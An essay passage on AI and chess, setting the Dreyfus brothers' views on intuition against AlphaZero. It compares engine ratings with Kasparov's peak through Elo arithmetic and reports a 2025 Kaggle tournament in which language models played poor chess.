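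The Dreyfus brothers' description of human learning has held up better than their forecasts about chess programs. They argued in their essay on expert systems that good and bad experiences strengthen successful responses and inhibit unsuccessful ones, which roughly describes how AlphaZero improved. AlphaZero's network also falls outside their 1986 claim about "logic machines," though it runs on ordinary digital hardware.

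Whether the network has intuition in a fuller sense depends on what the word means. If it includes the feeling Kasparov described when he sensed a new kind of intelligence across the board, one can reasonably doubt that a network has it. But no chess result could settle that question, and the skeptics had used the concept of intuition to predict chess results.

By August 2026 Friedel put the best programs at about 3600, roughly 750 points above Kasparov's highest rating of 2851. The Elo formula predicts that a player of Kasparov's peak strength would score about 0.013 points a game against them, or one draw in 38 games. A reader of Friedel's article still suggested that the world champion could outplay the strongest program with enough rest and twice the time Kasparov had. Friedel replied that, according to one expert, a champion with unlimited time could hope for one draw in ten games. That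 score corresponds to a rating gap of about 510 points, so the expert's estimate was considerably more favorable to the champion than the ratings are.

General-purpose programs have not shown the same strength. In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google-owned site for programming contests, held a chess tournament for language models, which learn mainly by predicting text. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by four games to none in the final, and Grok repeatedly gave away pieces. Hofstadter had expected that a program able to beat everyone at chess would also be able to talk about poetry. Both models could do that, but they played chess far below master level.
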